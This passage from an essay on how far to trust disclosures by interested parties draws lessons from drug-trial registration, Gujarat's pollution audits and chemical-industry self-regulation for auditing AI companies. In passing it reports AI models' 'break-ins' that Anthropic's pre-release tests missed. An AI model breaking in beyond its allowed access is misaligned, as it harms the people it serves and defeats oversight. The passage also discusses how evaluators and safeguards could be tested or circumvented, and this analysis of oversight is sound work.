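That condition often fails. A firm that has never run a test has nothing to disclose, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from a firm that ran the test and hid the result. This gives firms a reason not to run tests. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

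Silence is also weaker evidence against a company when disclosure has drawbacks. An AI company that doesn't describe how it protects its model weights may have poor security, or it may not want to help thieves. How much to infer depends on how often safe companies stay silent. Suppose 90% of safe companies and 30% of unsafe ones publish a certain figure. If safe and unsafe companies are equally common, a silent one has a 12.5% chance of being safe. But if publication has drawbacks and only 40% of safe companies do it, the chance is 46%, and readers learn almost nothing from silence.

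A good firm sometimes has a reason to keep quiet about good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that the weakest candidate with some good news has the strongest incentive to announce it, so announcing it can make a strong candidate look worse. They tested the idea on whether academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings. A company with an excellent reputation might have a similar reason not to advertise that it had passed an easy safety test.

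*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) points out that businesses disclose much less than the theory predicts. One reason is that people aren't suspicious enough of silence. In the paper's laboratory games, players with good information disclosed it and players with bad information tended to hide it. Many of their counterparts trusted the silent players too much, unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes.

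People seem to have similar trouble with selected evidence. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) had some participants play researchers who could choose a favourable sample, and others play evaluators who decided whether to approve the result. The participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly.

### Statements against interest

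A disclosure that hurts a firm's finances or reputation deserves more trust than one that helps it, because the firm has little reason to make it unless it is true. Suppose that companies admit a serious flaw in their product 20% of the time when there is one, and report one by mistake 1% of the time when there isn't. If the initial probability of a flaw is 50%, an admission raises it to 95%, while silence lowers it only to 45%.

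An Intel-funded study found gaps in Mobileye's safe-distance formula, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of its models' break-ins. Both are statements against interest, since neither company had much to gain from inventing the problem.

However, some admissions hurt the company less than they appear to. A company may confess because a journalist already has the story, or it may admit to a small problem and keep quiet about a larger one, as Cruise did when it reported a crash but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

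A company's admission that a test failed is excellent evidence about the test. It is only modest evidence that the company's other claims, such as its sales figures, are accurate, because a company could make a few honest admissions partly to seem trustworthy.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Some scientists consider it unfair to discount findings because they come from an interested party. Holman and Bruner quote three who argue that people in industry, government and universities attended the same institutions and often trained in the same laboratories, so it is "completely irrational" to suspect only the ones in industry. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from.

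An interested party's argument needs no discount if anyone can check it. Mobileye's proof that a car keeping a certain distance won't hit the car ahead is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. But the company's commercial interest may affect which braking values it would like regulators to assume.

A report of a test is different, because readers have to trust the firm about what it left out. In the example of the three tests, the source affects how likely readers should think unpublished failures are, though it doesn't refute the published pass. Readers who ignored the source would use 82% when the right answer was 67%.

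In Holman and Bruner's model, all the researchers are honest and rational, but the evidence still ends up biased because of whom the company funds. The scientists' shared education therefore doesn't settle how much to discount a company's findings. It is also hard to rely on a study's methods, because industry studies in the Cochrane review scored well on most of the usual checks and still favoured their sponsors.

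The objection identifies a real risk of discounting the same evidence twice. Once readers have the complete data from every test, they no longer need to guess how many failures the firm hid, so that part of the discount should disappear. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors already give less weight to trials funded by drug companies. If they discount by the right amount, a regulator that also adjusted the published results would make good drugs look worse than they are.

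Rejecting company research altogether would be a larger mistake. Companies often have the only data on a new product, and a biased study can still be informative. In sponsored trials, antidepressants looked better against competing drugs than they really were, but that doesn't mean they had no effect.

### Rivals, insurers and professional critics

Findings from a company's competitors deserve the same suspicion. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect was 83% for drug pairs that only companies had tested, compared with 39% where at least one trial had no industry sponsor. Companies favouring their own drugs at their rivals' expense would produce such a gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ.

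The dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, is one example. In 1996 an independent review of earlier trials concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's researchers criticised the earlier trials for using inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressant and for blinding that patients might have seen through. Critics replied that Pfizer's trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's keenest supporters didn't expect it to help. Both results could be correct, because they concern different patients.

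*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship, and Author Financial Conflicts of Interest* found that, among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, three of the four funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry funding or didn't disclose any. But three of the four reviews funded by competing industries had a high risk of bias, the same proportion as for the sweetener industry. These samples are small, but they give no reason to trust reviews funded by competitors more.

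Readers should discount a finding only when it serves the interest of the party that produced it. They should be cautious when a company finds that a rival's product is dangerous, but a finding that the rival's product is better than its own is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. For the same reason, it is easy to believe the European Commission's researchers when they report that Mobileye's formula braked needlessly far less often than their own model did.

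Insurers and campaign groups have interests too, even though they don't sell the product. The insurers behind the Waymo study have reasons to favour either result, so it isn't obvious how to adjust for their interests. A campaign group's likely bias is clearer, because an organisation that raises money to fight a danger has less reason to publish evidence that the danger is small.

Critics can also build careers on criticism. In October 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote that industry manipulation of technology research was "already well underway". Three months later they published their count of industry ties, which supported that view. They haven't released their dataset because it would identify individual researchers. That is a reasonable concern, but companies give similar reasons for keeping data confidential, and without the dataset readers have to rely on the group's judgement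 about what counts as a tie.

The group disclosed its interests in detail. For example, a centre to which two of its members belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, and one was named on a Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. The group also used only public sources and described its methods at length, so a sceptic could rebuild the count with some effort.

The discount should therefore depend on what a party can hide as well as what it wants people to believe. A company with the only copy of its test results can run ten tests and publish one. A campaign group using public crash records can also mislead people by choosing a misleading definition, as happened in New York with Waymo and the city's taxis, but its opponents can redo the calculation.

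## Registration, open data and independent audits

Readers give less weight to findings from a party with a stake in them, largely because of what it may have left out. A company can ease this concern by announcing its tests in advance, publishing its records or letting outsiders check its work. Some of these measures have worked better than others, and the best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

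### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers usually measure many outcomes in one trial. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of appearing to favour it. A trial with 10 independent outcomes has a 22% chance of at least one apparent success, and a trial with 20 has a 40% chance. Registration requires researchers to name their primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked, before they publish.

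*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded or administered by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
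| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, almost the same share as in the earlier trials.

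Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing treatments with effective drugs is an unlikely cause. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied, which counts against a shortage of promising new drugs. Less industry involvement is also unlikely, since companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.

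Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and they warn that their results may not apply to industry-sponsored trials.

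Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered there at the start. Late registration still prevents researchers from switching outcomes after they see the results, but only if they register before then.

For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, 57% looks high and 8% looks low, so registration probably explains only part of the fall. The fall is still consistent with Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect roughly disappeared among preregistered trials of psychiatric drugs.

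Registration would also work outside medicine. A robotaxi company could publish its benchmark and its definition of an injury crash before the year begins. Anthropic could have announced beforehand what result in its biology exercise would put Claude Mythos 5.2 over the threshold for novel weapons. Registration wouldn't stop either company from choosing an easy test, but outsiders could object before the results were in.

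### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average fee was 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

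Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
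- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

An audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it invented one reading at each of 15 plants, there was a 96% chance that the engineers would recheck at least one of the invented readings.

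Under the old system, 29% of readings showed a plant within the legal limit when it was over. For particulates (soot and dust), *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law but standard audits caught only 7%. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so dishonest firms alone don't explain the old system's problem.

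Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

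The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised the bonuses. They expected the changes to work best together. For example, rechecking some readings does less good if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

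Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require someone to check the auditors' work. J-PAL is the researchers' own network and has an interest in publicising its influence. The rules may work less well permanently than they did in a two-year experiment, because plants and auditors now have longer to find ways around them.

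### Responsible Care

The codes of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One of the trade association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that companies that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. Members also improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. A second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but few companies joined or left in those years, so it had little data for detecting one. King and Lenox were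 therefore more confident that the programme hadn't sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it down.

Even the weaker conclusion is not fully supported. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them. If so, the programme prompted some of that improvement, yet it would look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

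In later studies, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. They found the largest reduction, 85.9%, in accidents that involved process safety or violations of the programme's own codes. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary code may be enough to spread good advice that companies already have a reason to follow.

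Campaigners had less success getting information from members. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

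The industry did respond to criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Responsible Care executive replied to Lenox that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 the association also required every member to obtain certification from an outside party. King claimed some of the credit in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise".

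The evidence since then is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

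Certification may have failed where Gujarat's audits succeeded because the certifiers checked management practices instead of measuring pollution, and a plant with excellent procedures on paper can still pollute. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for a bad result. King and Lenox make a similar point about the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which one scholar judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

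### What a public record needs

A good public record lets anyone check a company's claims after an audit has ended. But records collected for one purpose are often misleading when used for another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's disengagement reports, which recorded how often a company's automated driving system disengaged during road tests. People used the reports to rank companies, even though one company might test on quiet suburban streets and another in the centre of San Francisco.

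The RAVE checklist is a set of recommendations for studies of automated cars' crash records. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the crashes and the miles in a study must match, and researchers must account for geography, road type, driving conditions and where the car is designed to operate. Industry researchers, including some from Waymo, helped write the checklist. Waymo can meet such a standard more easily than companies that don't publish their mileage, but critics can also use it against Waymo. Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes would fail the checklist.

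A checklist is not much use to outsiders without data. A minimum public record would have four parts, and most of them carry over from cars to AI models:

| Part of the record | Robotaxi company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Every crash above a stated severity | Every harmful action found in tests or in use |
| Exposure | Miles by city and road type, with and without passengers | Test runs completed and transcripts searched |
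| Definitions | What counts as an injury, and how the human benchmark was calculated | What counts as harmful, and who decided |
| Exclusions | Reports removed as duplicates or not real crashes | Discarded runs and earlier versions of the test |

AI companies are most likely to omit the last row, and it matters most for the problem of unpublished failures. Someone who knows that a model passed on the tenth version of a test can judge how much less weight to give the result.

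Outsiders can also test a product without the company's records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that no systematic third-party testing programme exists for automated cars and proposes one. The first part of the proposed programme resembles a driving test, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The second puts the driving system in simulated traffic where dangerous situations are much more common than in real life, then corrects for this. For example, if the simulation makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times more frequent, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

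This could replace a lot of test driving, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how its software works. But the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic. Several members of the team work at the University of Michigan institute that led the study behind Cruise's benchmark, and the institute could presumably benefit if regulators adopted the tests.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

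AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants used to, and decide how much to show them. The law does little to change this. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits, and the EU's Code of Practice, which often calls for independent evaluators, is voluntary.

METR took no payment for examining Claude Mythos 5.2, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR needs access to do this work, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can refuse access next time, so access could influence an evaluator much as a fee would. METR has criticised both Anthropic's reasoning and OpenAI's conduct, so there is no sign that its dependence on access has made it timid.

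Commercial auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Irregular is a security company that tests and audits AI systems for leading developers and governments. Three of its staff helped to write *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which recommends developing audit protocols for AI companies. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people follow the paper's advice, and that Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and workshop behind it. Irregular has a reason to want more audits, but once hired it also has a reason to keep its clients happy.

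RAND, which employed some of the other authors, tried to manage this conflict through peer review. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, gave them the full disclosure statement beforehand and asked them two specific questions:

- Could the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring have favoured the parties with a conflict?
- Does the evidence support the recommendations, and are they in proportion to it?

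These questions are better than a general request to watch for bias, because a reviewer can answer them by examining the interview questions and the scoring. Readers would learn more if RAND published the answers. Peer review can't replace an audit, because peer reviewers normally don't see what the authors left out.

An AI version of Gujarat's system might have a public body keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to developers. The developers would pay into a common fund, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. The main obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities. But even if the list had only three evaluators, a company couldn't dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

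Accuracy would also be harder to reward, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For AI, the public body could occasionally give evaluators a model deliberately trained to misbehave and see which ones notice.

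How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator may be able to check whether a released model refuses dangerous requests by using it as a customer would. Checking how often the model misbehaved in the company's own tests requires the full transcripts, including those from discarded runs. If the company claims to have found every serious incident, the evaluator has to search its logs and talk to staff without putting their jobs at risk.

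### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies can reasonably object that an audit would expose trade secrets, though the secrets aren't always very useful to a competitor. The US government withheld Tesla's Autosteer data as a trade secret, but the data mainly revealed missing mileage. Where the secrets are real, an auditor can see them in confidence and publish only its conclusions. The auditor should also say whether the company removed anything that affects those conclusions, as METR did in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

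Security is a stronger objection to audits at AI companies than at factories. Gekker and colleagues warn that governments may try to steal AI models, and each person given access adds to the risk of theft. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and computers, and most claims about a model's behaviour can be checked without handing over its weights. Attackers could also learn from an audit report how to get round a safeguard, so it makes sense to withhold those details until the company has fixed the problem.

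An AI audit takes far more expert time than Gujarat's audits of industrial plants, and it may delay a release. Gujarat's central fund paid only about $900 per audit, though that was nearly twice what plants normally paid. METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins was initially planned to last eight weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only about two months apart. If every new version had to wait for a review of that length, customers would lose useful improvements, including better safeguards. Regular audits of a company's tests and incident logs would cause less delay, and regulators could reserve pre-release reviews for models that might have crossed a dangerous threshold.

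These objections affect what an auditor should see and when, but they don't justify letting the company choose the auditor. A company may need to check that the auditor's staff aren't spies or working for a competitor. After that, an auditor chosen by someone else can sign the same confidentiality agreement and work in the same locked room.
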